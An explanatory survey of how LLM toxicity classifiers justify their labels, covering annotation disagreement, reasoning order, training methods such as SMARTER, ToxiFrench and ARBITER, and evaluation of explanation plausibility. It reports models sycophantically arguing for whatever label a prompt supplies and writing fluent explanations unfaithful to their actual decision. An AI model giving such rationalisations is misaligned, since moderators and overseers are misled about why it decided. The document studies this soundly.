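# Natural-language explanations from LLM toxicity classifiers: faithfulness, usefulness, and failures on slang and jargon

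## What a toxicity label and its explanation are

Toxicity classification means deciding whether a text, usually a post or a comment, is abusive, hateful or likely to drive people out of a conversation. Platforms and publishers use it to choose what to remove and what to pass to a human moderator, and chatbot companies use it to screen their systems' inputs and outputs. The decision is called a label, which in the simplest scheme is either "toxic" or "not toxic". Large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, can give a label and also write a sentence or a paragraph explaining it. That explanation may persuade a reader, reflect how the model arrived at the label, interpret the words of the post correctly, or help someone do a job, and it can do any one of these without the others.

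### Who decides what is toxic

Definitions of toxicity vary. A widely used one comes from Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments. Its documentation, *How it Works*, defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service also scores narrower attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Google is retiring the service, which will run until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

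Researchers define the boundaries of toxicity differently. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) separates hate speech from merely offensive language, because many messages are offensive without being hateful. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Chinese social media, defines unsafe content much more broadly, including veiled political references, sexual euphemisms and allusions to crime as well as insults. A label therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used, and a reason that justifies "toxic" under one definition may not justify it under another.

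People usually supply the labels that classifiers learn from, whatever the scheme. Mathew and colleagues hired crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They tried out 621 workers, kept 253, assigned three to each post and let the majority decide between hateful, offensive and normal. The three workers chose three different classes on 919 of the 20,148 posts. Overall agreement was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This was much higher than in other hate speech datasets. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) asked workers to classify tweets as explicit hate, implicit hate or no hate, and the workers were unanimous on only 45.6% of them.

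Some of this is plain error. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a classifier disagreed with the HateXplain labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed those 597 posts and found that the human label looked doubtful in 335. They didn't review the posts on which the classifier agreed with the label, so the error rate for the whole dataset is unknown.

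Other disagreements would remain however careful the annotators were. *ToxiREX* (2026) sorts disagreements by cause and has a category for cases where annotators gave different answers that were all correct. Labels also depend on who the annotators are. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares members of the group that a post targets with outsiders. The outsiders missed some harm that members saw, and they also saw harm where members saw none. They gave higher toxicity ratings than members did on posts targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites an older finding that amateurs label more text as hate than experts do, even when both groups receive training.

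A majority vote hides all this. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 whose makers settled disagreements by simple majority, and 78, more than half, whose makers did not report who the annotators were. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) argues that voting suppresses the opinions of minority groups and so biases models away from the people whom harmful content affects most. Voting can also hide disagreement about reasons, since annotators who choose the same label may highlight different words to support it (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, *Disagreeing Rationales*, 2026). A post may therefore have several good explanations, which is a problem for any test that grades a model against a single human answer.

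### Text as a series of probabilities

An LLM produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software takes the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Social Bias Frames*, describe this loop for an early model that produced both toxicity labels and short explanations; it stops when the model generates an end marker. For a prompt x and an output of tokens z₁, z₂, … zₙ, the probability of the whole output is a product:

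P(z₁ … zₙ | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x, z₁) × … × p(zₙ | x, z₁ … zₙ₋₁)

Researchers can use these numbers to study both a model's label and its stated reasons. Suppose a model gives the token "toxic" a probability of 0.9 after a post. If deleting one word from the post lowers the probability to 0.4, that suggests the word mattered. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (Mothilal, Roy and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities of the tokens in a stated reason to estimate how confident the model is in that reason, giving more weight to the tokens that carry its meaning.

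The model generates both the label and the reason one token at a time. Each token of the reason only has to be likely given the text before it, so the reason doesn't have to describe the computation that made "toxic" likely.

### One post in four forms

The post "I don't want to talk to Android people like you" contains no slur or profanity, but it is toxic because it tells someone that they are too low-class to talk to. In Chinese internet slang, "Android" can mean a person of low status, someone poor or lacking in taste. Cui and colleagues include a Chinese version of the post in a lexicon of new toxic expressions. Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* (2025) recounts how the influencer Hu Chenfeng called anything high-end "Apple" and anything shoddy "Android". Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic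 and negative sentiments' online* (2025) describes Hu's "Android people" as lower-middle-class consumers.

An explanation of that label can take several forms.

| Form | What it might look like for this post |
|---|---|
| Highlighted words | I don't want to talk to **Android people** like you |
| Implied statement | Android people are inferior |
| Free-text explanation | The post is toxic because it uses "Android", slang for a person of low status, to tell someone that they are not worth talking to. |
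| Reasoning trace | "Android" usually means a phone system. Here it describes a person. In Chinese slang it marks someone as low-class. The writer refuses to talk to such people. Label: toxic. |

Highlighted words usually come from a separate calculation rather than from text the model writes. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes one method, which deletes or masks each word in turn and records how much the model's output changes. The result is compact and ties the label to particular words, but it does not show what they mean. A person who thinks the post mocks phone owners and a person who knows the slang would both mark "Android". Mothilal and colleagues see a basic limitation in highlighting, because in much indirect toxicity no word or phrase is hostile by itself.

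An implied statement expresses what a post conveys about its target. A free-text explanation can also include facts that aren't in the post, such as what "Android" means in Chinese slang, but those facts may be false. The model writes a reasoning trace (or chain of thought) before the label, so it computes the label's probability from text that includes the trace. Sun notes that researchers introduced such traces mainly to get better answers and only later began to treat them as explanations.

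### The datasets behind these forms

Three datasets did much to define what counts as an explanation in this field. For the first, Social Bias Frames, Sap and colleagues gathered 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. Three crowd workers judged whether each post was offensive, seemed intended to offend, was sexual and targeted a group. If it targeted a group, they named the group and wrote two to four stereotypes that the post drew on, in a short fixed pattern. For "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", the implied statement is that women are less qualified, although no word in the sentence is offensive. Pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a post was offensive and 80.2% of the time on the exact group.

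HateXplain asked workers to highlight words instead. When the majority had judged a post hateful or offensive, workers marked the words that could justify that class. They marked between five and six tokens on average, in posts that averaged 23. Mathew and colleagues could not always get the original workers to do the marking, so some highlights justify a class that the person marking them had no part in choosing.

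ElSherief and colleagues also collected implied statements for their Implicit Hate Corpus. They built it mainly from the tweets of US hate groups, after filtering out openly abusive language. For each of 6,346 implicitly hateful tweets, two annotators wrote down the target group and the implied statement. Trained research assistants also sorted the tweets into categories such as irony, threats and white grievance, because these distinctions had proved too subtle for crowd workers.

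Annotators for the three datasets were not asked to write a full paragraph of reasons, but later researchers have built longer explanations out of the annotations. In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) used a template to turn HateXplain's highlights into sentences saying that the text contains hateful words and listing them.

All this material records how people justify a label. A model that learns to imitate it will write explanations like an annotator's, and may do so regardless of how it chose its own label. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use a very similar case, a text generator that learns from human explanations, to show that an explanation can be convincing with no guarantee that it reflects the model's decision.

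### Four questions about one explanation

Suppose a model labels the Android post toxic and writes, "The post insults people who own Android phones." The label is right, but the gloss, meaning the sense that an explanation assigns to a word or phrase, is wrong. Hu also applied the brand names to cars and universities, so a model that interprets "Android" as phone owners could miss the insult in "you went to an Android university".

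Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the label. Readers can judge plausibility from the explanation alone. They can't judge faithfulness that way, Jacovi and Goldberg argue, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the computation and loses part of it. Tests of faithfulness have to be indirect, and Sun reports a continuing dispute over whether some of them measure it at all, or only measure self-consistency, which is agreement among a model's own outputs.

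The gloss is a claim about language, so a reader can check it with speakers who use the slang or web pages that record it, without examining the model. The explanation's usefulness, which Sun calls utility, depends on who is reading it and why. A moderator wants to decide correctly and quickly, while a person whose post has disappeared wants to know whether to appeal. People also value different properties. When Di Bonaventura and colleagues asked 15 AI researchers what makes a good explanation, 73% wanted it to fit human reasoning and 20% wanted it to fit the model's.

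A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the others. The phone-owner explanation could easily convince a reader who doesn't know the slang, since people do quarrel about phones, but its definition of the slang would still be wrong. A real model trained by Cui and colleagues made this kind of mistake. It correctly labelled a sentence containing "ice deep underground", which in Chinese sounds like "mentally ill", but explained the phrase as mocking someone who is emotionally detached.

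The phone-owner explanation might also be faithful. If the model did interpret "Android people" as phone owners, and gave its label for that reason, the explanation accurately describes the model's error. An explanation that gives the slang meaning correctly would convince a well-informed reader, but it is unfaithful if the model would have returned "toxic" for almost any sentence containing "people like you".

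In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) show how easily a model can produce a convincing reason. They gave GPT-3, an early LLM, a tweet suggesting that someone ban the Nazis before worrying about the writer's tweets. The model wrote that the tweet played down Nazi ideology when asked why it was hateful, and that it merely made a suggestion when asked why it was not. Raters scored both answers 4 out of 5 for fluency. When the prompt also told the model to think step by step, the two answers scored 3.0 and 3.7 for persuasiveness. The prompt had dictated the label each time, so neither answer could explain a choice made by the model.

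Text like this can also do harm, because a persuasive defence of a wrong label may lead a moderator to remove a harmless post that they would otherwise have left alone. Accepting a system's output when it is wrong is called over-reliance. An explanation can, however, be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

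Even a correct definition of a term may not help the person who receives it. A moderator who has never seen "Android" used as an insult needs to know what it means. The post's author already knows, and if the platform has removed the post, a definition does not explain which rule they broke or how to appeal.

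## How models are made to give a label and a reason

### Asking for both in a prompt

The simplest way to get a label and a reason from an LLM is to ask for both in one prompt, the text that the model continues. A developer could submit the Android post like this:

> Decide whether the post below is toxic, meaning abusive, hateful or likely to drive people out of a conversation. Answer "toxic" or "not toxic", then give your reason in one sentence. Post: I don't want to talk to Android people like you.

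*SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) gives the model a list of possible labels with definitions, asks for a short step-by-step explanation followed by the label, and tells the model to identify the group that the post targets, if there is one. In two other versions of the prompt, it either asks for the label alone or supplies a label and asks why it fits.

The developer can add worked examples:

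> Post: People like you are why this forum is dying. Answer: toxic, because it tells another member that they are unwelcome.
>
> Post: This update is garbage and it killed my battery. Answer: not toxic, because it criticises software and attacks nobody.
>
> Post: I don't want to talk to Android people like you. Answer:

The model imitates the examples in its prompt, so they influence the length and style of its reasons as well as its labels. They can also make the labels worse. Nghiem and colleagues measured this with macro-F1, which scores from 0 to 1 how well a model finds the posts in each class without false alarms, then averages the scores across classes. When they put 16 examples of each class in the prompt, GPT-5-chat's macro-F1 on HateXplain rose from 0.56 to 0.62, but GPT-4o-mini's fell from 0.50 to 0.29.

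Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TOXIFRENCH*, tried the same thing with comments from French forums. With a prompt that only defined toxicity, the small model Qwen3-4B caught 66% of the toxic comments and correctly passed 89% of the harmless ones. With two toxic and two harmless examples, it caught 90% of the toxic comments but correctly passed only 68% of the harmless ones. The examples mainly made the model answer "toxic" more often.

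A platform with its own rules can write them into the prompt:

> Policy: (A) Do not insult other members for their income, class or possessions. (B) Do not threaten anyone. Complaints about products are allowed. Quote any words in the post that break a rule, name the rule, and then answer "remove" or "keep". Post: I don't want to talk to Android people like you.

A reader can partly check the answer to this prompt, without knowing anything about the model, by confirming that the quoted words appear in the post and that the rule covers them. An answer that passes both checks is a good justification under the policy, though the model may have chosen "remove" for some other reason.

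Finally, the developer can supply background knowledge that the model may lack:

> Background: In Chinese internet slang, "Android" can mean a person of low status. It can also just mean a phone or its owner. Explain which meaning fits the post, and then answer "toxic" or "not toxic". Post: I don't want to talk to Android people like you.

If the model now gives the slang meaning, that shows only that it can use the note. It still has to decide whether that meaning applies, since "I've always been an Android person" is probably about phones. A mistake in the note is also likely to appear in the explanation.

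### What the order allows one to infer

The first two prompts put the label before the reason, and the last two put it after. The difference matters because a model computes each token from the text that precedes it. Write x for the prompt, including the post, y for the label and r for the reason. When the label comes first, the model works through two probabilities in this order:

P(y | x), then P(r | x, y)

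When a model gives its label before its reason, the reason cannot have caused the label, because it did not exist when the model computed the label. Suppose the model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.6 and "not toxic" 0.4, and the software samples the label from these probabilities. In about four runs out of ten the label will be "not toxic", and the model will probably go on to explain why the post is harmless. The reason could still be accurate, for example if it mentions the word "Android" and that word did push the model towards "toxic". But the order gives no evidence that the reason is accurate, because the model would have produced a reason for either label.

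This argument covers only text that comes after the label. The request for an explanation is part of the prompt, so it comes before the label and may change it. Many current models also write a reasoning trace before they answer, sometimes hidden from the user. If such a model gives its label before its explanation, the trace could have influenced the label, but the explanation could not.

When the reason comes first, the order is:

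P(r | x), then P(y | x, r)

A reason written before the label can change the label, but it may not. Suppose "toxic" has a probability of about 0.95 after any trace the model is likely to write about the Android post. The trace then makes almost no difference. But if the probability drops to 0.3 after a trace that takes "Android people" to mean phone owners, that interpretation matters a great deal. A researcher can't tell these cases apart from a single trace and its label, and has to change the trace to see whether the label changes.

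Even before the model writes a trace, the post may also make it likely to answer "toxic", so that it writes a trace leading to that answer. The trace and the label will then agree, even if the model would have given the same label without a trace.

When the prompt dictates the label, as in Wang and colleagues' test of GPT-3, the model does not choose the label, so the reason it gives cannot explain a choice. Developers still often use such prompts because they produce training material cheaply.

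### Training on reasons for a known answer

To fine-tune a model, a developer takes prompts paired with the outputs they want and adjusts the model so that it gives those outputs a higher probability. If the model gives a token probability p, the error, or loss, for that token is −log p, which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. Standard fine-tuning tries to reduce the average loss over all the tokens of the output.

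Explanations for this purpose are scarce because annotators seldom write them at length, so many developers get them from a larger "teacher" model. They give the teacher a post and its correct label and ask it to justify the label. They then train a smaller "student" model to produce the teacher's text from the post alone. The method is convenient because every explanation in the training set supports the label the developer wants.

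Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, object that this encourages reasoning in support of a predetermined decision. The teacher does not have to work out whether the post is toxic, so its explanation may leave out doubts and evidence for the other side. If the human label is wrong, as it may well be for many HateXplain posts, the teacher is likely to justify it anyway, and the student then learns a fluent argument for the wrong label.

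Training of this kind also weakens the case for putting the reason first, because a justification often reveals its conclusion in the opening words. One explanation from a model trained by Nghiem and colleagues begins with the claim that the post uses "coded or indirect language" to disparage people, which is close to the dataset's definition of implicit hate, and ends with the label "Implicit Hate". That first sentence nearly settles the label, and the rest of the explanation can do little except support it. However, when another of their models contradicted itself, it usually gave a label at the start and rejected it at the end.

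DetoxLLM, a system that rewrites toxic posts in harmless language, treats every input as toxic and never outputs a label. Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, told ChatGPT that a text was toxic and asked it to explain why in at most three sentences, naming the type of toxicity. They then trained smaller models to write an explanation followed by a non-toxic version of the text. The training explanations all concern texts that the researchers had already classed as toxic, so they include no examples of a post being judged harmless.

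DetoxLLM writes its explanation before the rewrite, so the explanation could affect the rewrite. When Khondaker and colleagues built the system on Meta's LLaMA-2, a separate classifier judged 95.9% of the rewrites non-toxic when the model wrote explanations and 92.0% when it didn't. With T5, an older Google model, the figures were 74.1% with explanations and 75.4% without. Each figure comes from a separately trained model, so even the LLaMA-2 result doesn't show that a particular explanation guided the rewrite that followed it.

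Human raters judged most of DetoxLLM's explanations relevant and convincing, but they did not assess faithfulness.

### Training on a model's own right and wrong reasons

In their method, SMARTER, Nghiem and colleagues get much of the training data from the model they are training. They start with two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and a version of T5, and fine-tune both on an existing collection of posts with machine-written explanations. They then fine-tune both on 16 to 256 posts per class from the target dataset.

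Next, each model writes an explanation for every possible label of a post, correct or incorrect. For an offensive post in HateXplain, it explains why the post is offensive, why it is hate speech and why it is normal. Nghiem and colleagues use this step to exploit what they call the models' sycophantic tendency to argue for whatever answer the prompt contains. The models do not always do this. When the researchers gave both models the correct labels for 384 posts and asked them to justify those labels, 42 posts came back with conflicting labels.

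The explanation of the correct label becomes the "chosen" answer and an explanation of an incorrect label becomes the "rejected" one. With three classes, 100 posts yield 200 such pairs. The model then learns from the pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt x with chosen answer a⁺ and rejected answer a⁻, the loss is:

−log σ( β [ log (p(a⁺ | x) / p₀(a⁺ | x)) − log (p(a⁻ | x) / p₀(a⁻ | x)) ] )

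Here p is an answer's probability under the model being trained, and p₀ is its probability under the model before this stage. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which Nghiem and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to differences. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Both answers in a pair come from the same model and can be equally fluent. One is preferred only because it argues for the annotators' label. Training on the pairs can therefore make the model better at choosing that label, and it raised accuracy in most of the tests. But the pairs contain no information about which features of a post the model's own label depends on, so training on them with DPO can't teach the model to report those features in its explanations.

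In a second stage, Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on explanations written by the other. They also trained a classifier to tell the two models' explanations apart, and its results showed that each model had moved towards the other's style. The style of a model's explanations therefore depends partly on whose explanations it was trained on.

They then used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the explanations supported their labels. More than 96% did, for every model and dataset. This is evidence of self-consistency, but a model trained to justify given labels should score well on this test whether or not its explanations are faithful.

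### Training on reasoning written without the answer

For ToxiFrench, Delaval and colleagues had a teacher model, GPT-4o-mini, reason about 53,622 comments from French forums before anyone had settled their labels. The model followed fixed steps for each comment. It restated the comment, judged its tone and intent, identified any implicit toxicity such as irony or coded language, gave a score from 0 to 10, and decided whether the comment was toxic.

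GPT-4o-mini tended to call too many comments toxic, so the researchers mainly trusted its "not toxic" decisions. They automatically labelled a comment "not toxic" if the model had called it that or had given it a score of 3 or less. This covered about 90% of the comments. A native French speaker labelled the remaining 10%, but the researchers left the model's reasoning unchanged.

The reasoning and the label can therefore disagree in the training data. GPT-4o-mini scored every comment in that last 10% above 3, which counts as toxic. Only about 5% of the whole dataset was finally labeled toxic, so the human annotator must have overruled the model on roughly half of that 10%, or about 2,500 comments. On those comments, the student is trained on GPT-4o-mini's reasoning for a "toxic" label, followed by the answer "not toxic".

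The researchers also checked more than 500 of the traces and found them consistently human-like, although GPT-4o-mini could not always identify a name or an acronym. Delaval and colleagues argue that this is an advantage, because human moderators also lack complete knowledge and infer toxicity from context, and a model that does the same will depend less on facts that go out of date. When the surrounding words are hostile, this argument works better for the label than for the gloss. In the Android post, "I don't want to talk to" and "people like you" are enough to suggest toxicity, but not to work out what "Android" means.

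Delaval and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on this material. A reasoning trace has many tokens and the label has only one or a few, so the trace dominates the average loss. To correct for this, they multiplied the loss on each token by a weight that starts at 1. After each pass through the training data, the weight on label tokens goes up by a factor such as 5 and the weight on reasoning tokens goes down by the same factor. With a factor of 5, a label token counts 25 times as much as a reasoning token after one pass, and 625 times as much after two. The model learns the format of the reasoning early on, and later training focuses on getting the label right.

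Delaval and colleagues present this as a way to improve faithfulness, by which they mean that the conclusion matches the reasoning steps. This is narrower than faithfulness to the process that produced the label, and the new loss does not obviously achieve even the narrower kind, because it does not compare the conclusion with the reasoning. If a trace supports "toxic" and the correct answer is "not toxic", the growing weight on the answer trains the model to disregard the trace. In the test where they add the new loss, they report better accuracy but do not measure whether conclusions match their traces.

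### ARBITER and arguments for both answers

Islam and colleagues designed ARBITER to consider both possible answers before choosing one. ARBITER is a guardrail model, a classifier that screens what people type into a chatbot. They compare it with GuardReasoner, a 2025 guardrail that also writes a reasoning trace before its label. By their account, GuardReasoner's developers generated the traces with OpenAI's GPT-4o and retrained all of the model's parameters on them. Islam and colleagues instead generate the traces with Llama-3.1-8B and train that same model on them, updating only a small set of added parameters.

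The training data is made by giving Llama a user's prompt without its label. In one run, the model writes a safe hypothesis, which is the best case for a harmless interpretation. In a separate run, it writes an unsafe hypothesis. It is then given both, in random order, and writes a deliberation comparing them. The hypotheses are limited to 24 tokens and the deliberation to 40.

A finished output has five parts. For the invented request "Write a joke that makes Android people feel like trash", it might look like this:

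| Part | Possible text |
|---|---|
| Safe hypothesis | The user may want friendly teasing between owners of different phones. |
| Unsafe hypothesis | "Android people" may be an insult for low-status people, and the joke is meant to demean them. |
| Deliberation | Making people "feel like trash" fits an attempt to demean them better than friendly teasing. |
| Winner | unsafe |
| Final JSON | {"label": "unsafe", "explanation": ["makes Android people feel like trash"]} |

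JSON is a standard format that software can read easily. For an unsafe prompt, the explanation field must contain exact words from the prompt. For a safe prompt, it always contains the words "safe prompt", so the JSON alone gives no reason for letting the prompt through.

ARBITER's training uses the correct label, but introduces it later than the usual teacher method does. Llama writes the hypotheses and the deliberation without the label. Islam and colleagues then fill in the "winner" line from the label in the dataset, whichever side the deliberation supported. As in ToxiFrench, some training examples may therefore contain reasoning that contradicts the answer.

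They deal with the length of the reasoning by averaging the loss separately within each component of the output. The total is a weighted sum:

L = 0.1 L(reasoning) + 0.5 L(winner) + 1.0 L(label) + 1.0 L(evidence) + 0.1 L(format) + 0.2 L(alignment)

If the two hypotheses and the deliberation use all 88 tokens available to them and the label uses one, the standard average gives this reasoning 88 times as much total weight as the label. Here the reasoning has a total weight of 0.1 and the label has a weight of 1.0, so the label counts ten times as much as all the reasoning.

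Separate averaging seems to matter more than the exact weights. When Islam and colleagues varied the weights one at a time, the F1 score for unsafe prompts on one development set stayed between 87.0 and 88.7 out of 100. When they kept the two-sided reasoning but replaced their loss with the standard one, the score on the corresponding test set fell from 87.1 to 77.8.

During training, the alignment term pulls the model's internal numerical representation of the deliberation towards that of the hypothesis that matches the correct label. For unsafe prompts, it also pulls the deliberation's representation towards those of the evidence phrases. The term is meant to make the reasoning and the answer agree, which neither the standard loss nor ToxiFrench's weighting does directly.

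Training the model to make its deliberation agree with its label succeeds only in part. Two annotators examined 200 of the trained model's outputs and found that the deliberation agreed with the final label in about 85% of them, and the winner line in 99.5%. In roughly 30 cases, the model's comparison of the two sides did not support its label. Some of these deliberations may have failed to choose a side, since about 15% of the outputs did not carry out all three reasoning steps properly. Even after this training, the text before a label doesn't necessarily determine it.

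The evidence phrases come after the label in the JSON, so they cannot have caused it. ARBITER learned to produce them from annotations of the words that make a prompt unsafe. Those annotations did not record what ARBITER used to choose its label. Islam and colleagues separately test the connection between the phrases and the label by deleting the phrases and measuring the change in the model's confidence.

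Writing all this takes time. ARBITER needed 0.66 seconds per prompt, against 0.07 for a comparable model that does not write out any reasoning.

### Classifiers that read a policy at run time

All the systems above learn a definition of toxicity or safety from labelled examples, so a platform that changes its rules may have to retrain them. Some newer classifiers instead read the rules each time they run. OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. The developer supplies a written policy and a piece of content, and the model produces a reasoning trace followed by a decision. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* gives a simple example that puts the policy in the system prompt and requires the reply to end with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

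OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts a model that reads the policy with a conventional classifier, which has to infer the policy from examples. A gaming forum using gpt-oss-safeguard could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and revise it the same day. OpenAI later added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, announced in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026). OpenAI acknowledges that the gpt-oss-safeguard models are slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

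The models grew out of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding decisions that matched the correct judgments of human experts. Such a reward favours any reasoning that leads to the right decision, even if a person would not recognise it as following the policy.

In its announcement, OpenAI tells developers that they can review the model's reasoning to understand how it reaches its decisions. On the download page for *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the company advertises access to the reasoning as a source of "increased trust in policy decisions", but it also restricts the raw reasoning to developers and safety practitioners and advises against showing it to general users. A platform that followed this advice would have to write a separate explanation for the person whose post it removed.

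OpenAI is more cautious in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), which gives its test results for the two models. The company says it did not train the reasoning directly, partly out of concern that development choices can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. It warns that the traces can therefore contain hallucinated (made-up) content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply. If a trace cites a rule that isn't in the platform's policy, a developer can catch the error by comparing the two texts. It is much harder to notice when a trace cites a real rule that had no effect on the decision.

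OpenAI's tests do not show how often either happens. In the hardest classification test, the model had to judge each text under several policies at once and was counted correct only if it got all of them right. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5-thinking. The test scores only the decisions, and OpenAI does not report how well the reasoning matches the policy or the decision.

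## Whether an explanation looks right to a reader

Researchers measure an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to readers, by asking people to rate it, by calculating how closely it resembles one that a person wrote, or by having a second language model judge it. These methods have produced very different results.

### Ratings by people

In an early test, *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2023) showed crowd workers 100 implicitly hateful tweets, each with an explanation from either ChatGPT or a person. On a seven-point scale, ChatGPT's explanations averaged 5.39 for clarity and the human ones 4.68, but the two did not differ significantly in how informative they were. However, the human explanations were implied statements from the Implicit Hate Corpus, which are terse, such as "non-white people are enemies". ChatGPT wrote a full sentence of reasons,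 which alone could make its explanations seem clearer.

DetoxLLM, which rewrites toxic posts, also did well. Khondaker and colleagues asked two people to grade its explanations of 100 toxic texts from A to D. The raters gave an A for relevance to 86% of the explanations, for comprehensiveness to 69% and for convincingness to 70%. An A for convincingness meant that the raters thought the explanation might persuade users to change what they had written, but no actual users took part.

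Every text in that test was toxic, so the raters never saw an explanation of a false alarm. An explanation that named something objectionable had a good chance of being right, even if it exaggerated how toxic the text was. For a text that begins "Hey, how the hell are you?", one of DetoxLLM's explanations correctly points to the swearing but also calls the greeting a personal attack.

Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, did include false alarms. Their system looks up possible slurs in vocabularies built from Wiktionary, gives the entries to an LLM, and explains why it has flagged a text. Eighteen people connected with online-safety and digital-rights organisations rated the explanations from 1 to 5. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the LLM, the averages were:

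| Language | Content | Fluency | Flagged texts that most raters considered hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.24 | 4.66 | 92% |
| French | 4.45 | 4.65 | 96% |
| Greek | 3.35 | 4.12 | 75% |

Liartis and colleagues attribute much of the variation in content scores to wrong labels. When the system flagged a harmless text, its explanation tended to justify the decision with irrelevant details but usually remained fluent, so fluency is a poor guide to whether the label is right. The same 18 people had also decided which texts were hateful, and a rater who considered a tweet harmless was unlikely to approve of an explanation of why it was hateful, so the content score partly measures agreement with the label.

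Nghiem and colleagues removed that influence when they compared the two models they had trained with their SMARTER method. Both models explained the correct label for each of 342 HateXplain posts, and 14 crowd workers chose between the explanations. The workers preferred Llama's explanation 74.5% of the time on normal posts but had no significant preference on offensive and hateful posts. In a test like this, people may prefer one explanation and still think it poor.

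### The expert survey

Di Bonaventura and colleagues obtained a much less favourable result. They recruited 15 AI researchers, who on average rated their own expertise at 2.47 out of 5, between "advanced beginner" and "competent". The explanations came from four open models (FLAN-Alpaca, FLAN-T5, mT0 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2). The team prompted the models in three ways: with instructions alone, with three worked examples, or with background facts from knowledge bases. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 with and without such facts, for a total of five strategies.

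Before seeing any explanations, the participants rated how useful and trustworthy a system would be if it explained its classifications instead of only giving them. They then had an hour to work through as many texts as they could from a set of 70, drawn from HateXplain and the Implicit Hate Corpus. Each text came with up to four explanations. Afterwards, the participants rated usefulness and trustworthiness again.

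At the start, more than half of the participants gave usefulness the highest score. By the end, scores had shifted towards the second-lowest for usefulness and the lowest for trustworthiness. Di Bonaventura and colleagues report that usefulness scores fell by an average of 47.78% and trustworthiness scores by 64.32%.

The direction of the change is clearer than its size. On a scale from 1 to 5, a fall of 64.32% would take an average of 4 down to about 1.4, which requires more than half the participants to choose the lowest score. The paper gives that share as "above 30%", so the percentages may come from another way of scoring the answers. The second round of questions also omitted the comparison with a label-only system, so the two sets of ratings do not measure quite the same thing.

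Participants also named the main error they had noticed:

| Main error | Share of participants | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Logical errors, such as contradictions | 26.67% | 4 |
| Vagueness | 20.00% | 3 |
| Cultural bias, such as stereotypes | 13.33% | 2 |
| Hallucination | 13.33% | 2 |
| Irrelevant information | 13.33% | 2 |
| Other | 6.67% | 1 |

These figures are counts of people, so they don't show how many explanations contained each error. Cultural bias matters even if it is rare, because an explanation that repeats a stereotype can hurt the group that the post attacked.

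Eleven participants (73.33%) preferred explanations that fit human reasoning, while three (20%) wanted explanations that were coherent with the model's reasoning. One participant wanted an explanation to "guide my own reasoning".

With fifteen participants, the survey was too small for precise estimates, and it had no comparison group that rated the system twice without seeing the explanations. It is good evidence that explanations from these models disappointed this group, but the models are far behind current ones, so it doesn't show how the same people would rate explanations from a 2026 model.

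The reference explanations were another weakness. They came from templates that listed the hateful words or gave the implied statement. Participants first judged whether the reference explained the text well, and 38.55% of the references failed. If a reference passed, participants then judged whether each model's explanation "mean[s] the same thing". A model explanation could therefore score badly because it included something useful that the reference lacked, such as a definition of "Android".

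### Similarity to a reference

Highlighted words are fairly simple to compare with a reference. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a study of hate speech detection in several languages, measures plausibility as the overlap between the words the model marked and the words human annotators marked. If a person marks "Android people" and a model marks "Android people like you", the overlap is 0.5, because both marked two of the four words.

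Even here, the result depends on the formula. Muscato and colleagues report a correlation of 0.78 between two common measures of this overlap. One of the two has a correlation of only 0.01 with a third measure, which uses graded importance scores instead of a fixed selection of words.

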